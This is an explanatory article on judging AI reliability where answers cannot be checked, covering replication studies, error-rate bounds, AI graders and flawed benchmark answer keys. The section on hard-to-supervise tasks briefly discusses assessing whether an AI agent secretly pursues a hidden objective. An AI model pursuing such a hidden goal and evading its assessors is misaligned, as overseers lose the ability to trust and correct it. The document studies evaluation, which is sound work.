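# Evidence That an AI System's Judgements Are Reliable When People Cannot Check Them

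## Judgements that people cannot check

Developers usually find out how far they can rely on an AI system's judgements by comparing them with answers they already have. A judgement here means any verdict the system gives on a question, such as an answer to an exam problem, a grade for an essay, a forecast, a diagnosis or an assessment of a body of evidence. People also ask AI systems questions that nobody can answer yet, or that nobody has the means to answer. Developers have no answers to compare with these judgements, so the case for trusting them has to be indirect.

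Suppose an AI system judges whether each of 1,000 published research findings would hold up if other scientists tested it again on new data. Its developers can check only 600 of these judgements, because nobody has rerun the studies behind the other 400. If the system was right about 540 of the 600, a funder deciding which of the remaining 400 findings to build on would like to assume that the system is also right about 90% of those.

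A real example is SCORE, a programme announced in 2019 by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes its aim as producing confidence scores for about 3,000 publications in the social and behavioural sciences. The programme eventually sampled claims from 3,900 papers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports that replication teams tested 274 claims from 164 papers. That is about 4% of the papers, much less than the 600 in 1,000 in the hypothetical example.

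### Why a verdict goes unchecked

The most obvious reason people cannot check some judgements is that checking them costs too much. A replication needs new participants, new data and months of skilled work, and *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025) calls it infeasible to replicate everything. Where cost is the only obstacle, though, developers can still pay to check some cases, which is very useful because they can choose those cases at random.

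An answer can also arrive too late to inform a decision. SCORE began in 2019 and reported its main outcomes in 2026, so anyone who had to decide in 2021 whether to rely on one of the claims it studied decided without them. The study of COVID-19 preprints used predictions partly because a government in a crisis may have to set policy before a replication could finish. A smaller example is the public competition that the Center for Open Science launched in 2025, in which teams submitted automated predictions of whether claims would replicate. *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* reports that the teams scored 46 claims in the last round, and that the organisers had completed replications for 41 of them.

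Sometimes no available expert is able to check a judgement. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes confirming that a whole 50-page proof is valid from checking whether one disputed step follows from the step before. A mathematician may be able to do only the second. The paper uses the term "post-comprehension regime" for the situation in which people can no longer set and mark tests for the best systems. Before that point, a lack of expertise limits checking in much the same way as cost does. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) argues that few people can write and verify the hardest test questions, and that this work does not scale with headcount. After that point, more money and time do not help, at least until somebody learns enough to judge.

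Finally, experts can disagree even when they have the same evidence. For each of 100 papers in SCORE, at least five independent analysts used the same data to answer the same question, but chose their own methods. Of these reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect. A developer who wants to grade an AI system's verdict on such a question must first decide whose conclusion to count as correct, so the grade shows whether the system agrees with that conclusion, which is weaker evidence than showing that its verdict is right.

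### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Tasks also differ in how clearly people can define success. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, places research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy, taken from a 2024 essay by Jan Leike. Crisp tasks, such as proving a mathematical result, have clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on them. Fuzzy tasks, such as drawing conclusions about the implications of a research paper, have criteria that are hard to spell out, and reasonable experts may disagree on them.

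A task without clear criteria for success is not much of a problem if people can still judge the answers reliably. Hardly anyone could write down the rule for deciding whether a photograph contains a bus, but anyone can look at the photograph and check the answer. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with hard-to-supervise tasks, which lack clear criteria and on which human judgement of the result is also systematically flawed. Their main example is an overall safety assessment of a new AI agent, which estimates the probability that the agent is not pursuing a hidden objective. Assessors cannot safely put the agent where it could do serious harm and watch what it does, so they have to rely on substitute tests. They must decide how much each test bears on that probability, then combine pieces of evidence that may all be wrong for the same reason.

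The word "systematically" matters in that definition because adding reviewers would correct most independent, random errors but not errors that the reviewers share. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted a luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light waves, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon it. A large panel of distinguished physicists in 1880 would probably have marked the answer "there is no aether" wrong. Bowkis and colleagues argue that shared errors of this kind in AI-generated research would tend to go undetected.

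A question can be crisp without being checkable. Whether one of the 400 claims will replicate is a fairly crisp question once people have fixed a criterion for replication, but they lack the money or the time to find out. Whether the 50-page proof is correct is also a crisp question, but the proof may be too difficult for any available reader to check. In both cases the developers at least know that they have not checked the answer, whereas on a hard-to-supervise task they may wrongly believe that they have.

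### Reliability, validity and accuracy

In measurement theory, reliability means getting the same result on repetition. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) calls this consistency and defines it as getting the same outcome when the same task is run several times. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure it in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They run a system many times on one task and let p be the share of runs in which it succeeds. The system's consistency on that task is (2p − 1)², which they average over all tasks. A system that succeeds in half its runs scores 0, the lowest possible consistency, while one that succeeds in nine runs out of ten scores 0.64 and one that always succeeds scores 1. But a system that always fails (p = 0) also scores 1, so a system that rejects the same sound research claim in twenty runs out of twenty counts as perfectly consistent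 even though it is wrong every time.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks, the standard sets of questions on which researchers compare AI systems, to see how well each supported its makers' claims. They define construct validity as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about the thing it is supposed to measure. The idea comes from psychological testing, where nobody can observe a trait such as personality directly. In one of their examples, a mathematics exam taken without calculators uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a high score would not predict how well a language model handles large numbers. Only 53.4% of the articles they reviewed presented any evidence of construct validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes how correlations between scores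 can provide such evidence. Scores on several tests of the same ability should correlate, and the pattern of correlations should also distinguish that ability from others.

A system could predict perfectly which studies replicate and still mislead a reader who took "replicates" to mean that the effect is as large as originally reported. Most people count a study as replicated if the new data give a statistically significant result with the same pattern as the original. By that standard, 49% of SCORE's 164 papers replicated, but the effects in the replications were less than half the size of the original ones, 0.10 against 0.25 on the scale of a correlation coefficient.

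A second mistake is to treat agreement with experts as correctness. In *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) built three AI systems to predict how human experts would assess the replicability of claims. The systems matched the spread of expert opinion modestly well but failed to distinguish claims that replicated from claims that did not. The comparison with experts requires no replications, and on its own it would have made the systems look better than they were.

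Accuracy is the share of judgements that match the ground truth, which is the correct answer, whether or not anyone knows it. People who ask whether an AI system's judgements are reliable usually mean whether they are accurate often enough to act on, not just whether they are consistent. How accurate a system needs to be depends on how its judgements will be used. A system that is right four times in five would be very helpful for choosing which studies to rerun first, but it would be a poor basis for a public health rule that nobody intends to revisit.

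### What a test consists of

An answer key is the set of answers that a test treats as correct, and it can differ from the ground truth. In the example of the 1,000 claims, the key consists of 600 replication results. A replication of a true claim can fail by bad luck or because the team recruited too few people. Some of the system's 60 apparent errors may therefore be correct judgements, and some of its 540 apparent successes may be wrong judgements that match an error in the key.

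A held-out test uses cases the developers kept out of the system's training and development, so a good score cannot come from having seen the answers. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) reports a clear example. The researchers trained algorithmic agents on the outcomes of 402 replication studies and kept back another 30 outcomes from SCORE for the test, a prediction market that included both human participants and algorithms. Those 30 outcomes were unpublished at the time, so the participants could not look them up.

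SCORE has since published the results for the 30 claims, so their value as a test now depends on a language model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contain nothing. If the cutoff falls before publication, the training data do not include the results. A later model's training data may include them, and its correct verdicts might then come only from memory. For this reason, Bowkis and colleagues suggest using completed research from after a system's cutoff as test material.

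A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the claims it makes at 80% confidence are true. Rabanser and colleagues measure this by sorting judgements into bins by confidence and finding the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share that proved right. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more judgements. The Center for Open Science made the same comparison in its competition, where about 65% of the claims that teams rated between 0.6 and 0.7 should replicate if the ratings are calibrated. In the third round, claims in the most confident bins replicated much less often than the ratings predicted, though the Center warns against drawing strong conclusions from only 41 claims. A system can also be calibrated without being able to tell good claims from bad. In the competition's first round, 52% of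 the claims replicated, so a program that answered "50%" to every claim would have been very nearly calibrated.

### From the checked cases to the rest

Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, argues that evaluation is essentially prediction, because people test a system to forecast how it will do outside the test. Here, the system was right on 90% of the 600 claims where the truth was available. If the 400 unchecked claims resemble those in whatever makes the system go wrong, it should be right on about 90% of them too. That resemblance is an assumption, and all the risk in the forecast comes from it. *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* uses the term "epistemic bootstrapping" for the general strategy of building on what people can verify to reach much further. It also distinguishes checking an output from checking the process that produced it. The 600 results bear on the 400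 unchecked claims only as evidence about the process.

SCORE's results give a reason to doubt the assumption. Besides replicating studies on new data, its teams tried to reproduce published results by repeating the original analysis on the original data. Where the authors had shared both data and code, 91% of papers reproduced at least approximately. Where the teams had to reconstruct the dataset from public sources, 38% did. Mistakes in the reconstruction may account for part of that gap. Even so, the papers that were easiest to check also reproduced most often, so a developer who tested a system only on them would be testing it on unusual papers. Some selection of this kind is hard to avoid. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) started with SCORE's sample of over 3,000 papers and kept the studies for which the project had supplied original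 outcomes, because a reanalysis can't be graded without one.

The kinds of evidence for trusting a system beyond the checked cases differ mainly in the source of the correct answers. In an exam, experts write the answer key beforehand. For open problems, specialists review the system's answer, or a computer program verifies a formal proof of it. Researchers check forecasts against later events. Clinical trials compare outcomes for patients whose doctors use the system with outcomes for patients whose doctors do not, and follow-up continues to track outcomes once the system is in ordinary use. Consistency checks need no answer key, because they look for contradictions among the system's own answers. In other experiments, a weaker judge, human or machine, supervises a stronger system on questions whose answers the experimenters know but the judge does not. Researchers who study generalisation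 train a system on questions that people can check, then test it on harder ones whose answers they have withheld. Auditors, some of them AI systems, search a piece of work for faults, and sometimes researchers plant faults in advance to see how many the auditors find.

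## What a sample of test results can prove

### A run without errors

Suppose an AI system answers n questions, and experts check every answer and find no mistakes. The system may still make mistakes on questions of that kind, because a system that rarely makes mistakes will often make none on a short test. If it answers a fraction p of all such questions wrongly, and the test questions are drawn from them independently at random, it gets each one right with probability 1 − p and all n right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

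A tester can calculate an upper bound on the error rate p by solving for the value at which a clean run of n cases would have a 5% chance, the threshold statisticians usually use. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. A clean run of 300 cases supports the claim that the error rate is under 1%, and a claim of under 0.1% takes about 3,000. The 95% confidence level of these bounds means that if the true rate were above the bound, a clean run would happen less than 5% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that this system's error rate is below the bound, because that probability also depends on what people had reason to believe before the test.

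One mistake in n answers raises the upper bound on the error rate to about 4.7/n, so 299 right answers out of 300 support only the claim that the error rate is under 1.6%. For the system that judged 540 of 600 research claims correctly, the 95% interval for its accuracy is roughly 88% to 92%.

These figures assume that the test questions are independent random draws. If testers make 300 questions by rewording 30 originals, a clean run may be little more informative than 30 clean cases, which support only "under 10%". The bound also assumes that the answer key is correct, and it covers only the kind of question that the testers drew from. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that an ordinary program's reliability likewise means its reliability in a particular environment, and that the same operating system can be much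 more reliable at one site than at another.

### Failures too rare to test for

The number of test cases needed grows quickly as the tolerable error rate falls. To show that a diagnostic system misses fewer than one cancer in 100,000, a developer would need to test it on about 300,000 confirmed cancers without it missing any.

Aircraft software engineers faced this problem decades ago. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a flight system with an allowed failure probability of one in a billion during a 10-hour mission. At that rate, a single copy would run for about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, on average before failing. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait about 114 years on average for the first failure. Such a strict requirement is reasonable for a large fleet. Littlewood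 and Strigini cite a calculation that a rate of one failure per billion hours leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure among 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that receive few inputs in service but that testers can run very quickly. These need far less test time. If a system handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing takes 16 days. Many AI judgements fit this description, since a model can produce more verdicts in an afternoon than an institution would ask of it in a year. But 16 days at that speed means about 14 million tests, and somebody has to know the right answer to each one. Butler and Finelli add that deciding whether an output is correct often takes much longer than producing it. When judgements are hard to check, testers run out of known answers long before they run out of computing time.

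Alternating between testing and repair runs into the same limit. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command and control system whose developers fixed each fault as it appeared. After 40 failures, the estimated mean time to the next one was 289 units, and the testing had taken 22 times that long. After 130 failures, the estimated mean had risen to 1,054 units, but the testing had taken 70 times that long. Developers find and fix the common faults early, so the remaining ones are rare and slow to find. A repair can also introduce a new fault, in which case the failure-free runs from before the repair are weaker evidence of reliability. Developers who retrain a model after finding errors in its judgements are in a similar position, or arguably a worse one, because retraining can change its answers to unrelated questions.

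The usual reply is that engineers do not rely on tests alone. They also know how a system was built, how similar systems have performed and how its parts fit together, and they can use Bayes' theorem to combine that knowledge with test results. Suppose they think there is a 90% chance that a system's error rate is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 0.3%. The system would pass 300 test cases without an error 74% of the time at the lower rate and 41% of the time at the higher one, so passing them all raises the engineers' confidence in the lower rate to about 94%. If the alternative were an error rate of 2%, the same result would almost rule it out.

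So the tests are very good at excluding a bad system but poor at telling an excellent system from a good one. In the example, people had nearly all of their confidence in the 0.1% figure before the test, and that confidence is only as justified as their reasons for it. People who start out thinking that every error rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely should conclude, after 300 cases without an error, that the chance of another 300 without an error is about one half. Littlewood and Strigini accept that engineers can demonstrate higher reliability by combining different sources of evidence, but not enough to reach the most demanding targets. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software in its most critical category, but also recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high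 reliability.

### Cases that nobody checks

All of this assumes that testers can check any case they draw. Suppose they can check only 60% of a system's cases, and the system is right on 95% of those. Those cases contribute 0.60 × 0.95 = 57 percentage points to its overall accuracy. The other 40% contribute nothing if the system gets them all wrong and 40 points if it gets them all right. Its overall accuracy is therefore between 57% and 97%.

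The width of that range equals the share of cases left unchecked, and a better score on the checked cases moves the range without narrowing it. SCORE's replications covered only about 4% of its papers, so the range for a system that judged every paper would be about 96 percentage points wide.

Further assumptions narrow the range, and each of them can be wrong.

| Assumption | Overall accuracy | How it could fail |
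|---|---|---|
| Testers chose the checked cases at random | About 95% | They checked whatever was cheap or quick to check, or could see outcomes only for some kinds of case |
| Among cases with the same recorded features, accuracy is the same whether or not anyone can check them | Depends on the mix of cases | Something nobody recorded makes a case both hard to check and easy to get wrong |
| Accuracy on unchecked cases is at most 10 points lower | 91% to 97% | Nothing in the test results supports the figure of 10 points |
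| On unchecked yes/no questions, the system does at least as well as a coin toss | 77% to 97% | A misleading pattern can make it wrong about most of a whole class of cases |
| The system is no more accurate on unchecked cases than on checked ones | 57% to 95% | Some questions are easy but expensive to check |

The last assumption is probably the easiest to believe, but it barely helps because it lowers the upper bound without changing the lower bound.

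Researchers who want a single figure mostly rely on recorded features. Suppose 500 of 600 checked cases are easy, with 98% accuracy, and 100 are hard, with 80% accuracy, which makes 95% overall. If the 400 unchecked cases include 100 easy ones and 300 hard ones, the same rates predict 84.5% accuracy on them and about 91% on all 1,000. This is better than assuming 95% throughout, but it requires that the hard cases people cannot check are no harder than the hard cases they can. It also requires some checked cases of every type, because testers who have never checked a case from a certain field have no rate to apply to it.

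When cost is the only obstacle to checking, a small random sample is more useful than any of these assumptions. If testers paid to check a random 60 of the 400 remaining cases and the system was right on 57, its overall accuracy would lie between about 91% and 97% with 95% confidence, a range of about 6 points instead of 40.

### Formal results on what can be evaluated

Talwar (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, studies a related problem in which the evaluator has no fresh test cases. The developer may have trained the system on every test case, and the evaluator has only those cases, their correct answers and the system's answers. Talwar makes no assumption about how the developer built the system, and proves that the evaluator can estimate its accuracy well if and only if a fairly small set of distinct cases makes up nearly all the cases that arise in use.

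The proof that this condition is necessary uses two imaginary systems that both answer every test case correctly. On all other cases, one system is always right and the other always wrong. The evaluator has the same evidence about both, so must give them the same estimate, which will be badly wrong for at least one. If the evaluator has 600 of 1,000 equally common cases, Talwar's theorem implies that no method can guarantee an error below 20 percentage points. An evaluator who guessed 77%, the midpoint of the range from 57% to 97%, could be wrong by that much in either direction. The arithmetic is the same whether the developer may have trained on the test cases, as in Talwar's setting, or the test cases may simply be easier, as in the earlier example.

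Some uses meet the condition. Passengers repeatedly ask a transit agency's chatbot the price of a monthly pass, so its accuracy on that question matters even if the answer was in its training data. Talwar notes that in a collection of 4.2 billion words from Reddit, 1,000 distinct words account for nearly three quarters of the total and 100,000 for nearly 99%, so a moderate number of words might be enough to evaluate a system that reads English text aloud. Even then, the lack of fresh cases means the evaluator needs more labelled examples. If k distinct cases make up all the traffic, reaching a given precision takes roughly k times as many as a fresh random sample would require. New research claims, by contrast, each arise about once, so the evaluator would have to check nearly all of them.

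Talwar also considers an evaluator who can ask the system new questions without knowing the answers. This helps if the correct answers follow a rule of a known mathematical type. For example, suppose each question is a string of 0s and 1s, and the answer is whether certain digits, unknown to the evaluator, contain an odd number of 1s. The evaluator can scramble the question with a random string, ask the system about both the scrambled version and the random string, and combine the two answers into what the answer to the original should be. Repeating this exposes a system that follows one rule on familiar cases and departs from it elsewhere. However, the evaluator still needs enough correct answers to identify the rule, and nobody knows of a suitable family of rules for questions such as whether a study will replicate.

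Talwar's evaluator always has a fixed standard of correctness. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, studies tasks where the input does not settle what the output should be. Majumdar defines a task's reliability ceiling as I(X;Y)/H(Y), where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the correct output Y before anyone sees the input X, and I(X;Y) is how much of that uncertainty the input removes. If a patient is equally likely to have either of two diseases, and the medical record always makes one of them 90% likely, the ceiling is about 0.53. No model that has only the record can share more information than that with the true diagnosis, however large the model is.

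Majumdar sorts tasks by whether the input determines the correct output and, if it doesn't, why not. Arithmetic and formal proofs are "fully verifiable" because the input determines the output. Factual questions and diagnoses are "ideally verifiable" because more documents or medical tests could in principle settle the answer. Creative writing and open-ended advice are "unverifiable" because what counts as a good answer depends on the reader. "Verifiable" here means that a correct output is determined, not that anyone can check it, so a 50-page proof that no mathematician can follow would count as fully verifiable.

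The result therefore describes a limit on systems more than it guides testers. It assumes a known joint distribution of inputs and correct outputs, which nobody has for a real task such as judging research. Under its measure, a system that answered every yes/no question wrongly would also share as much information with the truth as one that answered them all correctly, because a reader could recover the truth by reversing each answer. Majumdar illustrates the theory with benchmark scores. On most writing benchmarks, the best models have similar scores, well below full marks. On the mathematics benchmarks where the best models have similar scores, those scores are nearly perfect. This pattern fits the theory, but noisy grading of writing could also produce it.

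### Stretching expert labels with an AI grader

Even when experts can check an AI system's answers, their checks are expensive, so developers often have an AI grader mark most of the answers. The share of answers the grader accepts is an unreliable measure of the system's accuracy. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that if the grader makes any mistakes, this share is a biased estimate at some levels of true accuracy.

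The bias can even reverse a ranking. Suppose a grader marks answers to yes/no questions by comparing them with its own, which are right 80% of the time. A system that is right on the same 80%, and on half of the rest, has a true accuracy of 90%. Its grade is also 90%, because it agrees with the grader on the 80% of questions that both get right and the 10% that both get wrong. A system that answers every question correctly gets a grade of only 80%, because the grader marks it wrong on the 20% of questions that the grader gets wrong. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove that this reversal always occurs when the graded systems are right wherever the grader is right and differ only in how many of the grader's errors they avoid. They also had Llama-3 70B, a model with 79% accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU, grade the ten models that led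 that test in July 2024, and its grades ranked them in a very different order.

A grader that agrees with experts on 90% of answers can still overstate or understate a system's accuracy by 10 points. Dorner and colleagues calculate that, without further assumptions, a grader would need to agree with experts on more than 99% of each system's answers to rank systems whose accuracy differs by a couple of points.

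A few expert labels can remove the bias. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-powered inference*, devised a general method that combines many machine predictions with a small set of trusted measurements. Applied to grading, it works as follows:

1. The AI grader marks a large random sample of answers, say 10,000, and accepts 88% of them.
2. Experts and the grader both mark a further 300 answers drawn at random from the same population. The experts accept 240 of them (80%) and the grader accepts 258 (86%).
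3. On those 300 answers the grader was 6 points too generous, so the evaluator subtracts 6 points from 88% and reports 82%.

If the grader wrongly accepted 24 of the 300 answers and wrongly rejected 6, the margin of error is about 3.6 points either way, compared with about 4.5 from the 300 expert marks alone. The margin shrinks because the experts now measure only the grader's net error, which varies less from answer to answer than correctness does. The correction works for any grader, but a bad one reduces the margin little or not at all.

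Angelopoulos and colleagues tried the method on scientific data. To show that more than 20% of galaxies have spiral arms, it needed 189 images labelled by people, while using the human labels alone required 449. A question about protein structure took 316 labels instead of 799, and one about gene expression took 764 instead of 900. Treating the machine's predictions as correct gave narrow confidence intervals that missed the true value in every case.

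The guarantee again depends on random sampling. If experts label only the answers they find easy to judge, they will measure the grader's error on easy answers and use it to correct the results for all answers. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the method to some differences between labelled and unlabelled cases, for instance by reweighting when only the mix of inputs has changed, but the method cannot estimate the grader's error on a kind of case that experts never label. A correction measured on one system may also be wrong for another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that comparisons between models are more fragile than estimates for a single model for this reason, so it is safer to collect new expert labels for each system.

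For right-or-wrong scoring, Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method of combining a machine grader's marks with expert labels can make each expert label worth more than 1/(1 − ρ²) labels, where ρ is the correlation between the grader's marks and the correct marks. In the worked example ρ² is 0.44, so the 300 expert labels would be worth at most about 535, even with unlimited machine grading. Their main theorem concerns a grader that agrees with the correct marks at least half the time but no more often than the system being tested is right. For such a grader ρ² cannot exceed one half, so each expert label is worth at most two, and an evaluation that would take 3,000 expert labels without the grader still takes at least 1,500 with it.

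If a system and its grader are each right 95% of the time, each makes mistakes on 5% of the answers. At best, the grader catches every real mistake and raises an equal number of false alarms, so it flags 10% of the answers. Half of the flagged answers are correct, but only experts can establish that share. In this best case, each expert label is worth about 1.9 labels used without the grader. If the grader catches only half of the real mistakes, and half of its alarms are false, each expert label is worth about 1.3.

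The theorem matters most for the newest systems, because a developer may have no grader that is better at the task than the system being tested. The fewest experts can mark these systems' answers, and their low error rates take the most cases to measure. A grader can be more useful for older or weaker systems. If it makes one fifth as many mistakes as the system, each expert label could in principle be worth up to ten. Dorner and colleagues found smaller gains in practice. On MMLU and MT-Bench, a benchmark of chatbot replies, yes-or-no marks from the grader made each expert label worth less than two, except when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the grader report its confidence helped a little, but each label was still worth less than two when the model being graded was stronger than the grader. The models in these experiments are now old, but the theorem doesn't depend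 on which models are used.

The factor-of-two limit assumes that the experts label a uniform random sample. Sampling each type of question separately might do somewhat better, but Dorner and colleagues rarely saw it more than double the value of a label for leading models. More importantly, the limit assumes that grading is about as hard as answering. Where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, a grader that could not have solved the problem may still be more accurate than the system that did, and the limit no longer applies. Where checking is as hard as answering, paying people to grade instead of using machines does not avoid the limit, because the theorem covers any cheap substitute for an expert, including a majority vote of crowdworkers.

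## Benchmarks with answers written by experts

### How a hard exam is made

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that the experts' answers are correct. When an exam is hard enough to challenge the best AI systems, few people besides its makers can check the answers, so the makers have to give some reason to believe they are correct.

In 2023, Rein, Hou and colleagues published GPQA, an influential benchmark of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A specialist wrote each question and revised it after a second specialist in the same field had tried it and sent comments. A third specialist then tried the revised question, as did three capable people from other fields, who could search the web. The specialists agreed with the answer key on 65% of questions, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes they recognised afterwards. The people from other fields spent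 more than half an hour per question on average and got 34% right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

The specialists' 74% is not very reassuring evidence that the answer key is right. The outsiders' results show that a system is unlikely to do well just by finding the answers on a web page. Developers usually report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that the specialists answered correctly and most of the outsiders did not. Choosing questions this way makes the key more credible but removes the questions on which specialists disagree. By the end of 2025, developers of leading models were reporting scores above 90% on this subset.

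Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released in 2025, has 2,500 questions in many more subjects. Its makers gave each proposed question to leading models and sent it to human reviewers only if the models failed, which kept the exam hard. However, a model also "fails" a question when its answer is right and the proposed answer is wrong.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 proposed questions have wrong answers, and the models can answer 80% of the other 950. The filter removes 760 questions with correct answers and keeps the other 190 and all 50 faulty ones, so the share with wrong answers rises from 5% to 21%. The reviewers then have to find those 50 among 240 questions selected for being difficult.

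### Errors in answer keys

Reviews of the hardest exams have found a lot of errors. FrontierMath is a set of unpublished mathematics problems, written and vetted by mathematicians, that typically take a specialist hours or days to solve. In May 2026 Epoch AI, the research institute that runs the benchmark, announced on its page *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version came out on 12 June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that 42% of the problems had errors.

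According to systems-analysis.ru, Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 FrontierMath problems and removed 12, or 42% in total. Some changes were to the problem statements, so 42% is not the share of answers that were wrong. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, an aggregator's summary of Epoch's posts, reports that scores rose after the correction while the ranking of models stayed broadly similar.

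HLE has had several outside reviews. FutureHouse, a research non-profit, estimated in 2025 that published evidence contradicted about 29% of the answers to HLE's text-only chemistry and biology questions. The most thorough review is *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese company Alibaba. The team had specialists examine the problem, answer and explanation for each of the 2,500 questions, and compared the answers with those of several AI models. They accepted 668 questions as released and revised 1,143, some only in the explanation. They could not determine whether the other 689 were sound.

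They then tested models on the text-only questions before and after the revisions. The last two columns below cover only questions where the reviewers changed the problem or the answer.

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, revised | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
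| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |

GPT-5.2 gained 10 points overall and 38 points on the changed questions, which implies that those questions make up about a quarter of the text-only exam. Newer models have since replaced most of the four models tested, but the comparison still shows how much a faulty answer key can distort scores. The four models kept their order overall, but GPT-5.2 moved from third to first on the changed questions, so the errors had lowered its score there more than those of the two models above it. The models also looked less overconfident after the revisions, because the original exam had marked some of their confident and correct answers wrong.

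One reason for caution is that the reviewers treated disagreement between models and the answer key as a sign of a possible error. Specialists made the final decisions, but the reviewers were less likely to notice a wrong answer in the key if the models gave the same answer. The method therefore tends to find errors whose correction raises the models' scores.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, used a simpler version of the same check, reviewing any multiple-choice question that no more than one model had answered correctly according to the key. The review found two wrong answers in the key to a high-school exam with 25 multiple-choice questions, an error rate of 8%. It would have missed any wrong answer in the key that two or more models had also given.

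An 8% error rate in the answer key makes little difference when the systems being tested are weak, but it causes most of the recorded errors when they are strong. Suppose a system is right on 98% of questions, is as accurate where the key is wrong as elsewhere, and never makes the same mistake as the key. It gets credit only when it and the key are both right, so it scores 0.98 × 0.92, or about 90%. About four fifths of its answers that are marked wrong are actually correct. Under the same assumptions, a system that is right 99% of the time scores about 91%, so halving the real error rate raises the score by less than one point.

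No system can score above 92% on this exam without giving some of the key's wrong answers. A score of 97% would be a bad sign, since the system must have matched the key on at least five of the eight points where the key is wrong. It may have memorised the key, or it may make the same mistakes as the people who wrote it. A developer who did not know about the errors would report 97% as better than 90%.

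### Revising the key before scoring

If most of a strong system's disagreements with the answer key are errors in the key, it makes sense to examine them before marking them. Amazon's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset* introduces a procedure based on this idea, called audit-then-score. Its purpose is to test AI fact checkers, which judge whether the scientific literature supports the claims in AI-generated research reports.

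In one study, PhD-level specialists verified claims from reports in their own fields to produce an answer key. Some of the claims had known answers, but the specialists were not told which. Working alone, they judged only 60.8% of these correctly. A single sentence in such a report may draw on several papers, and checking it takes long reading and sustained attention.

Under audit-then-score, an AI fact checker that disagrees with the current key must submit evidence and a written argument. An auditor, who can be one of the specialists, compares the argument with the original reasons and changes the key if the challenge is stronger. The researchers score the fact checker only after this audit. Over four rounds, accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 60.8% to 90.9%. The same specialists did much better when they compared two worked-out arguments than when they had to find and interpret all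 the evidence themselves.

This procedure corrects only the errors that somebody disputes. Suppose a key is wrong on 80 of 1,000 questions and a system is wrong on 20. If the system's mistakes fall on other questions, there are 100 disputes, and auditors who settle them all correctly will give the system its true score of 98%. If the system's 20 mistakes all match mistakes in the key, there are only 60 disputes. The auditors correct 60 of the key's errors, never see the other 20, and give the system a score of 100%.

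Auditors can also accept a persuasive challenge that is wrong, which makes the key less accurate and raises the challenger's score. The hidden claims guard against both problems, because the researchers can count the errors that remain in them. But hidden claims must have answers that somebody has already established, and auditors may do worse on other claims. Amazon reports that its fact checker scored 83.4% on the resulting benchmark, against 69.1% for a strong earlier system. Some of that lead may come from the revisions to the key, since Amazon's checker raised the challenges that led to them.

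### Contamination and secrecy

Even with a correct answer key, an exam can overstate a system's ability if the system has already seen the answers. Contamination means that exam questions, or close variants of them, have got into a system's training data. If a system would get 70% on fresh questions but remembers the answers to a fifth of the exam, it scores 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.70, or 76%. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of the 31 models it examined. It also cites a finding that the inflation grows with the size of the model, so the same leak would raise a large new model's score more than a small old one's.

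Esposito and Zhang argue that contamination mainly affects easy questions, because specialists write the hard ones under controlled conditions and fewer copies circulate. Publishing a hard exam removes that protection. HLE is public, and Zhai and colleagues have also released their corrected answers, so the next generation of models could train on them.

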